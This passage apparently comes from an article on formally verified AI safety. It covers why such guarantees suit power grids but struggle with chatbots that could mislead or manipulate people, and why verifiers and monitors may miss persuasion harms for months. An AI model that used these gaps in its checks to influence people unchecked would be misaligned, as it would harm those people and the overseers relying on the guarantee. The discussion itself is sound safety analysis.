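The method is far less suited to human persuasion, such as a specification that a chatbot must never mislead or manipulate anyone. Ammann agrees with Dickson that chatbots are a poor fit for the method.

Dickson asks whose mind the developers would have to model, since the user might post the chatbot's answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger. Harm is also hard to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. Worden adds that many unforeseen consequences of AI will be social rather than physical, so a world model meant to block harmful outputs must cover how people think and interact.

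A grid also depends on people, but in a way that is easier to model. Nobody can say when a particular household will boil a kettle, but total demand from a million households is fairly predictable because their choices mostly average out. A persuasive message could remove that predictability by making many people do the same thing at once.

Bounding people's behaviour instead of predicting it doesn't solve the problem either. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could allow a set of possible behaviours for each person. If the set includes everything people have ever done after reading something, the verifier will reject almost any message. If developers narrow the set, they have to show that nobody will behave in the ways they left out. Experiments can measure whether a message changed someone's opinion more easily than whether it did so by fair means. A monitor might not detect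 a problem for months, and no backup controller can make a person forget what they read.

One commenter asked Ammann how anybody could construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that people are safe from any message shorter than some number of bits, but nobody knows what that number is. A sentence of 100 letters carries roughly 100 bits, so a strict limit would rule out ordinary conversation, though it might permit a system that answers only yes or no.

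This problem can also arise in favourable domains. Electricity companies sometimes ask customers to use less power at busy times. An AI system could balance the grid under a sound guarantee and also write those requests, but the guarantee would not cover how the requests affected people's behaviour.
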